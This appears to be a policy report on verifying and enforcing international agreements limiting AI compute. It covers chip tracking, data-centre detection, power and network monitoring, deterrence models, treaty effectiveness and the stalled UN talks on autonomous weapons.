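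None of the technical layers of verification is ready. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, estimated that most methods needed years of research, but that governments could use physical access instead of many of them. Harack and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, thought states could verify rules on data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort.

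| Method | What exists | What is missing | Expected time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registers | Physical counts at declared sites | Full records of chips already sold | Counts could start now |
| Satellite images and power records | Detection of large sites | A way to find small or disguised sites | No estimate |
| On-site inspection | Visits and cameras | Political consent | Could start now |
| Security features in chips | Basic versions in current chips | Designs that resist a hostile state | Years |
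| Secure processors beside chips | Designs and prototypes | Tests and mass production | Under two years to design and test one version |
| Power sensors | Tests on single chips | Tests on large clusters | Years |
| Rerunning declared work | Early pilots | Computers that both sides trust | Years |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Established practice | Evidence that they work against a state | Could start now |

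The estimate of under two years dates from November 2024, and comparable devices that companies are building in 2026 are still prototypes.

### Following the chips

Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for secret buildings, because chips come from a few factories but could be hidden in many places. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) point out in *How to Catch a GPU* that only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and that TSMC dominates the advanced packaging that joins memory and processor. Inspectors could follow each new chip from the factory to a declared data centre, then check random samples to confirm that the chips were still there. If tracking failed, governments could stop production. But China increasingly makes its own AI chips, so inspectors would need access to Chinese factories as well as Taiwanese ones.

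States could also check roughly where a chip is without entering the building. Several servers at known places would each send the chip a message and time its signed reply. A signal cannot travel faster than light, so a quick reply shows that the chip is nearby. The weakness is that someone who extracted the chip's secret signing key could reply from another machine and make the chip appear to be somewhere else.

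Neither method accounts for all the chips already sold. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI data linking 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the rest, about 1.1 million are in China and 3.4 million belong to other owners, some known and some not. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of these too, which would leave around a million. These are probably scattered among many owners, but if they were all H100s and one government gathered them, they could perform about 3 × 10²⁷ operations in 90 days, more than any major treaty proposal would allow. Knowing a chip's owner also does not reveal its location, and the data centres Epoch AI has identified house only 15% of the total.

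### Could a government hide a data centre?

Suppose a government hid 10,000 H100s and used them to train one model for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds. At 10¹⁵ operations a second each and 40% utilisation, they would perform:

10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 3 × 10²⁵ operations

With cooling and other equipment, the site would draw roughly 14 megawatts (MW). Koopmanschap and Barten put it at about 10 MW. The run would use three times the EU's compute threshold for systemic risk and would pass the MIRI draft's ceiling for new models on the third day. It would still fall well short of 10²⁶ operations, the level at which California's SB 53 and *The Frontier Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, define a frontier model.

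Turning the calculation round shows how large a site a cheat would need to reach each limit in 90 days:

| Operations | Where the limit appears | H100s needed | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | MIRI draft: ban on new models | 320 | 0.5 MW |
| 10²⁵ | EU AI Act: presumption of systemic risk | 3,200 | 4.5 MW |
| 10²⁶ | SB 53 and the Frontier Act: definition of a frontier model | 32,000 | 45 MW |
| 10²⁷ | *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human*, two treaty proposals: ban | 320,000 | 450 MW |

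Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably find undisguised data centres above about 10 MW. A site of that size needs cooling towers or large chillers, which look odd beside a building of only 2,000 square metres. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of air-cooled chiller as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre shipping container. Electricity records also become less useful as sites get smaller, because the world has perhaps 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW but millions of commercial customers that use about as much power as 100 H100s.

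The 10 MW figure is based on one study, published by Joshua Clymer in 2025, which used a classifier to identify data centres in satellite images. The classifier recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that four is a small number, and add that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. A government trying to hide a data centre would also take precautions. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could rule out a disguised site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although one at the upper end would be hard to conceal.

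The sceptics are therefore right that 2,900 chips could go unseen from above. This is a serious problem for the MIRI draft, which requires governments to find clusters of more than 16 chips. They would have to rely on sales records and informants. A ban at 10²⁷ operations would be far easier to police, but it would permit training runs a thousand times larger. Coe and Vaynman make a related point about nuclear weapons. A few hidden bombs matter less under a treaty that allows a hundred than under one that allows none, so inspectors can tolerate more doubt.

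### Checking what known chips are doing

Most of the world's computing power for AI is in places that governments already know about or could find, so much of verification would be checking how declared chips are used. On-site inspection is the simplest way to start. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates it as deployable now, but labour-intensive and impossible to do continuously.

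Inspectors could learn something about how a data centre can be used from its cables, without reading any code. When thousands of chips train a model together, they have to exchange huge amounts of data, whereas chips that run a trained model for users send and receive little more than text. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The operator could keep serving customers but could not efficiently use the whole building for one training run. A single group of 128 H100s would take more than seven months to reach 10²⁴ operations, although it could exceed the MIRI draft's lower limit on further training in less than a month.

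#### Security features inside the chips

A chip could help verify its own work. A feature called secure boot lets it start only with approved system software, which could then sign a record of each model the chip trained or ran. Another feature, Confidential Computing, lets two parties run an agreed program on encrypted data without either seeing the other's secrets. An inspector could use this to test a model without access to its weights. An article in Lawfare describes a demonstration by the non-profit OpenMined, the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic, in which the parties could inspect the code in advance. The article argues that such code is safer than a human inspector, who remembers what they see.

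The code can be trusted only if the chip that runs it is secure. Researchers with small budgets have repeatedly broken the hardware security of leading companies, and manufacturers often cannot repair a flaw in a chip they have already sold. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. An agreement between the United States and China would also require each country to trust chips designed by the other's companies. For these reasons, Baker and colleagues expect current security features to fail against a determined state.

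#### Devices on the network

A separate device avoids some of these problems because engineers can design it for security alone and fit it to existing machines. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, set out a design for one that would sit on every connection between a data centre and the outside world. It would work roughly as follows:

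1. The device computes a hash of all the data that passes through. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data, and it does not reveal what the data say.
2. The inspectors receive only the hashes. The operator keeps the data and can check that nothing else has leaked to the inspectors.
3. Later, the inspectors pick some hashes at random. The operator must supply the matching data to a secure facility, where computers check whether the declared work would have produced them.

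The inspectors would need to check only a small sample of the records. If the operator has misreported a fraction p of them, k random checks will find at least one false record with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. If one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 checks give a 96% chance of catching the operator, however much data the site handles.

The device also rewrites parts of the traffic in which an operator could hide a message. This would make it hard to send out the results of secret work, but would not stop the work. The device also depends on physical monitoring to make sure nobody has laid another cable or carried out a storage drive. Cankaya and colleagues have not built the device, but they expect a small team of engineers could build a demonstration version in a few months.

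*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026), a MIRI working paper, describes a system that governments could add quickly to existing data centres. The system combines network taps, isolated checking computers and random sampling. Cankaya presents it as a draft and asks specialists to point out its flaws.

#### Power sensors

Training draws power in a distinctive pattern, partly because the model's weights are updated at regular intervals. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power supply of a single Nvidia H200 and recorded 930 five-second samples. Their detector distinguished training from ordinary use of a model and from non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models that were new to it. They then tried four ways of disguising training. For three of them, a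 strengthened version of the detector caught at least 99% of the disguised training, even though the disguises were new to it.

A detector trained on examples of cheating may miss a new method. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) therefore trained software to recognize permitted work and flag everything else. In a test on one H200 GPU, the software detected all 188 periods of training that Kimpson had hidden among permitted work, usually within about three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

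That false-alarm rate would be a problem in a large data centre. If every chip behaved the same way, 10,000 of them would produce more than 1,100 false alarms an hour. Inspectors could ignore many of these, since a large training run would trigger alarms on thousands of chips at once. A greater weakness is that the software compares everything with a recording of permitted work. If the operator secretly trained a model while inspectors made that recording, the software could miss later training without any sign that it had failed. Inspectors would therefore have to control the chips very closely while making the recording.

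Governments may not allow sensors on individual chips. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) found that a meter measuring a whole facility could still detect training in which the chips work in step, and that hiding such training from the meter was expensive. A single meter would be cheap and would expose few other secrets, but it would show only that training was going on, not whether it was permitted.

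#### Repeating some of the work

Inspectors could check the details of a declared training run by rerunning random parts of it on other chips and comparing the results. The operator would have to hand over its data and part-trained weights, so both sides would need to trust the building where the rerun took place. Baker and colleagues suggest that the inspectors provide and run the computers while the operator controls everything that leaves the building. Technical problems remain, because the same calculation can give slightly different results on different chips, and an operator might forge records that pass the test.

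Repeating the work also makes power measurements more useful. The meters would show how much computing a site had done in total, the reruns would confirm the declared part, and inspectors could investigate any gap. The method is too imprecise to catch small violations. Lucid Computing, a start-up working on verification, aims to estimate computing from power with an error of no more than 10%. At a site with 100,000 H100s, a consistent error of that size could hide the work of 10,000 chips, so a government could carry out the secret run in the earlier example at a monitored site, without needing a hidden building.

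### The first pilots

Two companies have begun to test whole systems. One of them, the hardware firm Amodo, is building a pilot that uses network taps and reruns on a rack of H200s, according to its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. Amodo suggests claims that verification tools in general might check, such as that chips are only running models, not training them, or that training follows an agreed program and data. It asks companies and governments which claims matter most.

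Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a pilot with 16 H100 GPUs at a government-funded research institute. The institute will run its normal work on them, and its own team will try to defeat the verification system. Lucid does not review the team's test plan in advance, and both sides have agreed to publish the results even if the system fails. They plan to finish within 18 months and have not yet published any results.

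This independence matters because a company that sells verification has an interest in reporting that it works. Lucid acknowledges that this is "not a treaty-grade verification stack" and that nobody has solved the problem of scaling from two servers to 100,000 chips. It also cites a review by Amodo, which found that researchers had made good progress on the algorithms for rerunning work, but not on securing the computers that would do it.

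Governments could speed this up. In late July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI laboratories, including Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta, asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary (Nolan, 2026). The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, recommends that American officials use the dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. Even a joint test on a few dozen chips would show whether engineers from both countries could agree on what counts as proof of compliance.

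### Whistleblowers, interviews and spies

Insiders are the best hope of finding a site that satellites miss. A government could put a data centre underground or underwater, but it would then need specialist builders, any of whom could reveal it. Large AI projects also involve many researchers. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, Meta 529 to Llama 3, and Google DeepMind 1,254 to Gemini.

Baker and colleagues suggest regular private meetings between staff and inspectors, so that a whistleblower would not stand out by asking for one. Staff could also see some of what their employer had declared and report anything false. Interviews might reveal a violation even if no one intended to report it, since a large group would struggle to tell the same lie consistently. To protect trade secrets, the two sides would agree in advance on a narrow list of questions.

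These methods need no new technology, but nobody knows how well they would work against a state that vetted a small team and watched it closely. They would probably work less well in China than in the United States, where companies find it harder to keep secrets. There could also be fewer potential witnesses if AI systems increasingly build their successors, as Amodei says they do, because a secret project would then need fewer people. Somebody would still have to build and maintain the data centre.

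Intelligence agencies can investigate without the other side's consent. Even smaller countries without large agencies could benefit, because the United States and China would have strong reasons to watch each other. But an agency that finds a violation may be unwilling to reveal how it knows, which makes it hard to convince others of it before governments decide how to respond.

### Why the checks would become harder

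Better algorithms would steadily shrink the site needed to cheat. If algorithms improve as fast as the MIRI draft assumes, a 90-day training run that takes 10,000 H100s today would take about 3,300 in one year, 1,100 in two and 370 in three. Satellites can probably find a site that holds 10,000 H100s, but one that holds 370 could pass for an ordinary commercial building. Newer chips would shrink the site further.

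Baker and colleagues accept that no agreement could hold back a particular capability for ever. They see verification as a way to gain time for governments to understand the newest models and prepare defences before similar ones spread. This is a reasonable aim for risks that defenders can prepare for, such as cyberattacks. It is less reassuring to anyone who fears an uncontrollable superintelligence. For that risk, MIRI proposes restricting research into better algorithms, but inspectors would find this even harder to verify, because a researcher can develop an idea on a whiteboard and test it on a few chips.

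A cheat could also spread training over several sites. Two sites with 5,000 H100s each would draw about 7 MW apiece, and both would be too small for satellites to detect reliably. Scher and Thiergart expect cheats to do this if a treaty bans large runs, and conclude that inspectors might have to monitor fairly small data centres. Limits on outside connections would make it harder for declared sites to take part in such training. For undeclared sites, governments would again depend on chip records and informants.

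Compute limits also miss much of what people do with finished models. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists safety tests, test results and how people use a system among the claims states might want to verify. The tools for checking declared work could in principle cover these too. But Scher and Thiergart warn that the science of testing models is at an early stage, so inspectors could confirm that a developer had run the agreed tests and still not know whether the model was safe. A small group using a powerful model for an attack might also need so few chips that their work would fall within the margin of error.

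Military rules would be harder still. Harack and colleagues expect severe political obstacles to detailed rules on mobile devices that use AI, such as weapons. The Shenzhen understanding on military AI has the same problem, because to verify it, American and Chinese inspectors would have to see how each other's commanders make decisions in combat, which is among the last things either army would reveal.

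## What would deter a state from breaking the agreement?

If inspectors or spies found a secret training run, other governments would have to decide how to respond. The American strategist Fred Iklé raised this problem in a 1961 article, "After Detection—What?", and research on AI verification mostly leaves it open. Scher and Thiergart left enforcement out of their study, and Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they don't specify what response would deter a violation.

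### Why nobody can compel a major state

The UN Security Council is the closest thing to a world authority. It can order every UN member to impose sanctions and can authorise force. But the United States, China, Russia, the United Kingdom and France can each veto its decisions, so it cannot punish any of them, or a state that one of them protects. This limits proposals that copy nuclear treaties. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) uses the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a model, under which serious violations can be reported to the Security Council. That might deter Brazil, which has no veto, but would not deter the United States or China.

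MIRI's draft treaty, by Scher and colleagues, has the same gap. Its Executive Council could order extra monitoring, require a state to give up AI hardware, or call for sanctions. But the United States and China could each veto any decision, so the council could not use these powers against either of them.

Courts can't be relied on to deter violations, because the International Court of Justice can judge a dispute only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction. In 1986 it ruled that the United States had broken international law by arming rebels in Nicaragua and mining the country's harbours. The United States had already withdrawn from the case, and it later vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply.

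A government can also leave a treaty lawfully. Chayes and Chayes (1993) write in *On Compliance* that the most basic principle of international law is that states are bound only by their own consent, and many arms treaties include a right to withdraw. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) describes the 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) as perhaps the closest precedent for an AI agreement. Either side could leave START with six months' notice if "extraordinary events" had jeopardised its supreme interests. A similar clause in an AI treaty would warn the other parties of a withdrawal but would not prevent it.

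### How large the penalty has to be

Without a world police force, other states have to make cheating a bad bet. Let p be the chance that they catch a cheat, G the cheat's gain if they don't, and S the penalty if they do. Assume for now that a state loses the whole gain when it is caught. On average, cheating is then worth (1 − p)G − pS, so it fails to pay when:

S > G(1 − p)/p

| Chance of being caught | Penalty needed when G = 10 |
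|---|---|
| 80% | More than 2.5 |
| 50% | More than 10 |
| 20% | More than 40 |
| 5% | More than 190 |

A modest penalty is enough to deter cheating if detection is good, but if detection is poor, the penalty needed may be larger than any government can impose. Detection alone could deter cheating if cheating were expensive. For example, if hiding a data centre cost 1 and success were worth 10, a state with more than a 90% chance of being caught would lose on average even with no penalty.

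The table probably understates the penalty needed to deter cheating on an AI agreement, because a state that is caught may keep much of what it gained. Inspectors can shut a data centre, but they can't be sure of finding every copy of a trained model. If the state keeps half the gain, the penalty at p = 0.8 has to exceed 7.5 instead of 2.5. Other governments may also decide not to respond. If the chance that they respond is only one in four, the required penalty rises to 30.

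Mathematicians have studied such problems for decades as "inspection games", which *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) traces to work by Melvin Dresher and Harold Kuhn on arms reduction treaties. The solution usually involves some randomness, because a state that knew the inspection schedule would cheat between visits. Later models also allow for false alarms. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a state is cheating, and inspectors catch 80% of cheats but wrongly accuse 5% of honest states. About 36% of their accusations would then be false. Governments would hesitate to impose a severe penalty with that much risk of punishing an honest state, even though a penalty has to be severe to deter cheating that often goes undetected.

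Punishing a violation usually hurts the punisher too. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) includes a version of the game in which a detected violation leaves both sides worse off than if the inspected state had complied. That version seems right for the United States and China, because both would suffer if either punished the other.

### Who could punish whom

| Response | Who could use it | Against whom | Main weakness |
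|---|---|---|---|
| Reciprocal withdrawal | The United States and China | Each other | Restarts the race |
| Economic sanctions | Large economies, or the Security Council | Mainly smaller states | Large economies can retaliate |
| Exclusion from benefits | The parties together | States that value membership | Excluding a major state hurts everyone |
| Chip denial | The United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan | States that import chips or chipmaking tools | Leaves existing chips running |
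| Force | Strong military powers | States without nuclear weapons | Risks war and is usually illegal |

The simplest deterrent is the threat of reciprocal withdrawal. Under the Vienna Convention, a serious breach of a two-party treaty lets the other side suspend or end it, so the United States could resume development if China cheated, and vice versa. Withdrawal needs no vote in an international body, but it can be slow. The United States publicly accused Russia in 2014 of violating the treaty on intermediate-range missiles but did not withdraw until 2019. The threat also deters a government only if it prefers the treaty to a race and cheating has not already given it a decisive lead. And a government that expected a race to end in extinction would be threatening to do what it feared most.

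Sanctions have worked better against small states than large ones. Libya, under mandatory UN sanctions from 1992, handed over two suspects in the Lockerbie airliner bombing in 1999. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Western governments froze roughly $300 billion of its central bank's reserves, but Russia kept fighting. China can also retaliate. When the United States raised tariffs sharply in April 2025, China restricted exports of rare earths, which American manufacturers needed, and the two governments agreed a truce in May. Chayes and Chayes conclude that sanctions are costly, hard to organise and of doubtful effect, so governments seldom use them.

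#### Exclusion from benefits

States can also enforce rules by shutting a violator out of something it values. Hathaway and Shapiro (2011), in *Outcasting*, argue that international law relies mostly on this method. Their examples include the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Its parties may trade certain chemicals only with one another, and a party that breaks the rules can lose its trading rights. Nobody would respond to illegal pollution by polluting more, so the treaty created a separate benefit that the parties could withdraw.

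An AI agreement could deter violations by cutting off violators' access to chips, shared safety research or jointly built models. This would give the parties leverage over a country such as the United Arab Emirates, which wants a large AI industry but imports its chips. They would have much less leverage over the United States, because expelling the largest member would remove most of the benefits of membership.

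Hathaway and Shapiro illustrate the imbalance with a dispute over online gambling. The World Trade Organization (WTO) found that the United States had illegally restricted gambling sites based in Antigua, and allowed Antigua to suspend intellectual property obligations worth $21 million a year. By 2011 Antigua had not done so. It bought 58% of its imports from the United States and had far more to lose from a quarrel than the United States did.

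Exclusion also fails against a state that has little left to lose, as Hathaway and Shapiro found with Burma, which was already isolated when they wrote. American chip controls create a milder version of this problem with China, because the United States can't threaten to withhold chips that it already withholds. It would first have to restore some of the trade, as the MIRI draft would, so that China had something to lose by cheating.

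#### Cutting off chips

Chip denial is a form of exclusion, and probably the strongest one for now. It would cut a violator off from TSMC, ASML and the three makers of high-bandwidth memory (SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States). Koopmanschap and Barten think a covert factory for frontier chips is infeasible today, so a country that lost access to these companies could not secretly replace them. Taiwan and the Netherlands could in theory cut off the United States too, but Taiwan depends on American weapons for its defence and would be very unlikely to try.

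The threat of losing foreign chips weakens as China builds its own supply. Suppose losing them all would be a penalty of 20 for a country that imported all its chips. With G = 10, that penalty deters cheating if the chance of detection is above 33%. Chinese suppliers have 41% of their home market. If the penalty shrank by the same percentage, to about 12, the chance of detection would have to exceed 46%. This somewhat exaggerates the change, because China still wants Nvidia's better chips and foreign machines for its own factories.

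Denial also leaves a violator with the chips it already has. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* suggests using chips that need a renewable licence to keep working, or that switch themselves off once they pass a compute limit. An international body could then shut down a data centre without entering it. But the violator would have physical possession of the chips and plenty of time to bypass the controls. China would also have good reason to refuse to run its economy on hardware that foreigners could disable.

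#### Force

The UN Charter forbids force against another state except in self-defence or with the Security Council's approval. Strong states have used force anyway to stop weapons programmes. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. The 2025 strikes damaged Iran's facilities, but Iran then suspended cooperation with the international inspectors, which made what remained harder to monitor.

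An air strike on a data centre in a small country is imaginable. An open strike on one in China or the United States would risk nuclear war, so a threat to launch one would be hard to believe. Covert sabotage is less dangerous, but it could also escalate.

### Responding before it is too late

Even a severe penalty deters little if it comes after the violator has gained a decisive advantage. Arms control specialists call the time between an open violation and that advantage "breakout time". Negotiators of the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, for example, wanted Iran to need at least a year to produce enough enriched uranium for one bomb, so that other governments would have time to respond.

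Breakout time could be much shorter for AI. A state with 100,000 H100s that openly abandoned the agreement could carry out 10²⁶ operations in about a month and 10²⁷ in under ten months. Nobody knows how many operations would produce a decisive advantage, or whether any number would, so negotiators could not calculate a safe margin the way they did for uranium.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a related case, in which a leader and a follower agree to pause but the follower secretly carries on. The leader stays paused until it has detected the violation and put its response into effect, or until the pause ends. For the agreement to hold, that delay must be shorter than the time the follower needs to catch up.

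A follower that complies with the pause still adds to its chip stock, which shortens the time it would need to catch up if it later cheated. In the paper's calibrated example, catching up would take 12 months if the follower cheated at the start, 8.61 months if it first complied for a year, and 5.74 months if it complied for two. A rule requiring detection within a year could therefore become inadequate even if it looked adequate when the parties signed. If the follower began cheating in month 12 and the leader detected it ten months later, the inspectors would have met their deadline but the follower would already be ahead. The parties would have to speed up their response every year, or limit the growth of chip stocks as well as the use of chips.

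Governments could save time by agreeing on penalties in advance. *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) describes how the WTO did this for trade. Before 1995, a country that lost a trade case could block the ruling. Under WTO rules, retaliation goes ahead unless every member, including the country that won the case, agrees to stop it. The same rule would solve part of the veto problem in the MIRI draft, because China could not block an American response on its own.

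Denying major states a veto over penalties would not fully solve the problem, because they could still disable the institution that authorises the penalties. By 2017 the United States was blocking the appointment of judges to the WTO's appeals body, which has had too few judges to hear cases since December 2019. A government that loses a case can therefore stall the ruling by appealing.

### Do treaties change what states do?

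The largest statistical test so far is discouraging. Steven Hoffman and colleagues published it in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2022. They searched 24,096 records, Hoffman wrote for Democracy Without Borders, and found 224 studies that measured a treaty's effects. Only about 82 gave enough detail for the team to combine their results. Poirier and Hoffman, in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, summarise the findings:

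- Treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects.
- Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had no measurable effect overall. A few may have done harm.
- Outside trade and finance, enforcement mechanisms such as financial sanctions or expulsion were the only design choice that seemed to help. Provisions for complaints, oversight and transparency did not.

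The last result matters for AI because many proposals focus mostly on transparency. A registry of data centres may do little if nothing happens to a government that files false information. The published protocol, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, shows that Hoffman's team planned to compare enforcement mechanisms before it saw the results, so it is less likely that the team tried many comparisons and reported the one that worked.

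Still, this is weak evidence about a US-China agreement. The review covered only treaties with more than two parties, which excludes the American-Soviet arms treaties. It also put very different outcomes, such as trade flows and child labour, on one scale by measuring how far each estimate was from zero relative to its margin of error. On that scale, a large study of a tiny effect can score as high as a small study of a big one. States also choose whether to accept enforcement, and those that already intend to comply may be the most willing to agree to penalties. In that case, compliance that would have happened anyway would look like an effect of the penalties.

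Some of the underlying studies may also be wrong. Chilton and Posner (2018), in *Treaties and Human Rights*, warn that two trends can look related when neither causes the other, which can lead ordinary tests to find a treaty effect where there is none. This is a reason to be careful with the review's most surprising result, that the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child was associated with more child labour.

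Two other findings are more encouraging for a narrow AI deal. Treaties negotiated by smaller groups did better, and Mathieu Poirier, a co-author, told Nautilus (*Do International Treaties Work?*) that fewer than about five countries seemed to work best. He also said that trade and finance treaties succeeded with or without formal enforcement. One plausible reason is that members of a trade agreement provide each other with daily benefits and can withhold them from a member that breaks the agreement. A treaty that only required states to give up AI development would lack that advantage.

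### Deliberate cheating and honest failure

Chayes and Chayes would dispute that treaties need tough penalties. They assume that states generally intend to comply. Governments work hard to negotiate treaties, officials then treat the rules as routine, and anyone who proposes an outright violation has to win an argument inside their own government. A treaty also changes how other states react. If the Soviet Union had built a missile defence system with no treaty in place, the United States would probably have responded with a limited military or political move. Because the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty restricted such systems, the same act would have damaged all areas of the relationship between the two countries. In the deterrence condition, signing a treaty therefore raises S even if its text contains no penalties.

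The managerial school holds that most breaches happen because the text is ambiguous, the state lacks the money or staff to carry out its promises, or the changes take longer than the drafters expected. Its remedies are clearer rules, technical help and discussion. These explanations don't fit the Gothenburg Protocol of 1999, a treaty on air pollution that had clear language and gave its parties enough time. States with greater political capacity did not comply with it any better than others.

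Downs and colleagues accept that states usually keep their agreements but think the managerial school draws the wrong lesson from this. They compare treaties to school orchestras. An orchestra that rehearses less may still make few mistakes if it switches to easier music, and governments prefer treaties they can keep without much effort. So a high rate of compliance doesn't show that enforcement is unnecessary. It also matters how deep the treaty was, meaning how far it required states to depart from what they would have done anyway.

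Cold War examples offer quite persuasive support for the argument that deep arms cuts require formal penalties. The first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks produced a 1972 agreement that froze the number of land-based missile launchers at the existing level, counting those the Soviet Union was already building. The second agreement, in 1979, would have allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50–70%. START went much further, cutting warheads by about 40% with no formal penalties, which counts against the argument. One reply is that the Soviet political system collapsed soon afterwards, so it is hard to know how many weapons Moscow would have kept without the treaty.

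A simple model shows why deeper treaties need stronger enforcement. Two countries with tariffs of 100% agree to cut them, but each is tempted to raise its tariffs again. To sustain a 5% cut, each must threaten two periods of retaliation. Even the threat of permanent retaliation can sustain a cut of only about 37%, because as the cut deepens, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits of the deal.

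By this measure, the Council of Europe's AI convention is shallow for the EU because the EU already had matching law, so we could learn little from good compliance there about whether states would comply with a compute ceiling. The MIRI draft would be one of the deepest treaties ever written, since it would stop companies from doing what they are spending hundreds of billions of dollars to do. Evidence from undemanding treaties can't show that states would comply with the MIRI draft without strong penalties.

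Both accidental and deliberate breaches would probably occur under an AI treaty. A country with few specialists might miss a university cluster of 20 chips, and a laboratory might honestly disagree about whether it was training a new model or modifying an old one. Threatening sanctions in such cases would discourage governments from admitting mistakes, so technical help and a quick ruling on what the treaty means would do more good. A hidden site with 10,000 chips would be different, because it could not result from misreading a definition.

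The Washington Naval Treaty suffered from both ambiguous terms and outright violations. Its drafters never defined "naval base" or "fortification", which left room for honest disagreement about Japan's Pacific islands. But Downs and colleagues report that Japan's cruiser Atago was 20% heavier than Japan had announced, and clearer wording would not have prevented that. The United States missed most of Japan's violations, and domestic politics discouraged it from responding to the ones it knew about or suspected.

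## How voting rules and domestic politics block treaties

Inspections and penalties matter only if states first agree on a treaty, and one or two governments can sometimes prevent that. The clearest example involving AI is autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. States have discussed these weapons at the UN in Geneva for about 13 years. In November 2026 they again failed to agree to negotiate a treaty.

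### Thirteen years of talks

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. Most of its rules are in five protocols, each covering one category of weapon, such as incendiary weapons or blinding lasers. A state can accept some protocols and not others. The parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. They last adopted a protocol in 2003.

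The parties decided in 2013 to discuss autonomous weapons, and in 2016 they set up a formal group of government experts. In 2019 they endorsed eleven non-binding guiding principles. Supporters of a treaty hoped to start negotiations at the review conference of December 2021, but the parties agreed only to keep talking, according to Al Arabiya's *UN talks adjourn without deal to regulate 'killer robots'* (2021). Amnesty International UK cited opposition from Russia and the United States.

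In 2023 the parties asked the experts to draft "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". That wording let governments work on a text without deciding whether it would become a treaty. In September 2025, 42 states said the draft was good enough to negotiate from. A year later, more than 70 states said so, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

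The experts adopted their final report in early September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. It describes what makes these weapons distinctive, affirms that the law of war applies to them, and calls for human control and judgement. The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, called this "a monumental result", according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting. Austria's delegate complained at the same meeting that the text had lost important paragraphs and that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute. Both may be right, since Russia and Austria could accept the same report partly because it left out much of what they disagreed about.

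The UN General Assembly decides by majority vote, so its votes better show what most governments want. Its First Committee, which deals with disarmament and includes every UN member, has passed a resolution on autonomous weapons each year since 2023. The middle two votes in the table come from Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024) and a 2025 update from the same campaign. The latest comes from Løvold (2026), *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*.

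| Year | For–against–abstaining | What the resolution did |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164–5–8 | Asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views |
| 2024 | 161–3–13 | Arranged talks in New York open to all states |
| 2025 | 156–5–8 | Urged CCW parties to finish the draft "with a view to future negotiation" |
| 2026 | 163–5–9 | Called on them to "advance to negotiations on an instrument" |

The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea cast the five votes against the 2026 resolution. Support for a treaty is somewhat weaker than the 163 votes in favour suggest, because an "instrument" can be non-binding. General Assembly resolutions also cannot bind the CCW's parties.

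### The review conference of November 2026

When the parties met on 16 November, they had two proposals for a treaty mandate before them. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027 and a draft protocol by the end of that year, according to *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026). Elmer Schialer of Peru, who chaired the committee responsible, proposed 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028.

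By the middle of the week, the Stop Killer Robots campaign had counted 98 states in favor of a binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). Jurist, a legal news service, describes the same 98 as "supporting or open to negotiating" one, a weaker claim. But Schialer's plan did have clear majority support.

On the first day of the conference, before delegates reached substantive issues, Russia blocked the agenda in a dispute over the rights of observers, which Arete News covered in *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). Russia had already argued in September that non-governmental organisations had no automatic right to speak at CCW meetings, according to the United Nations' transcript of the preparatory meeting's first day.

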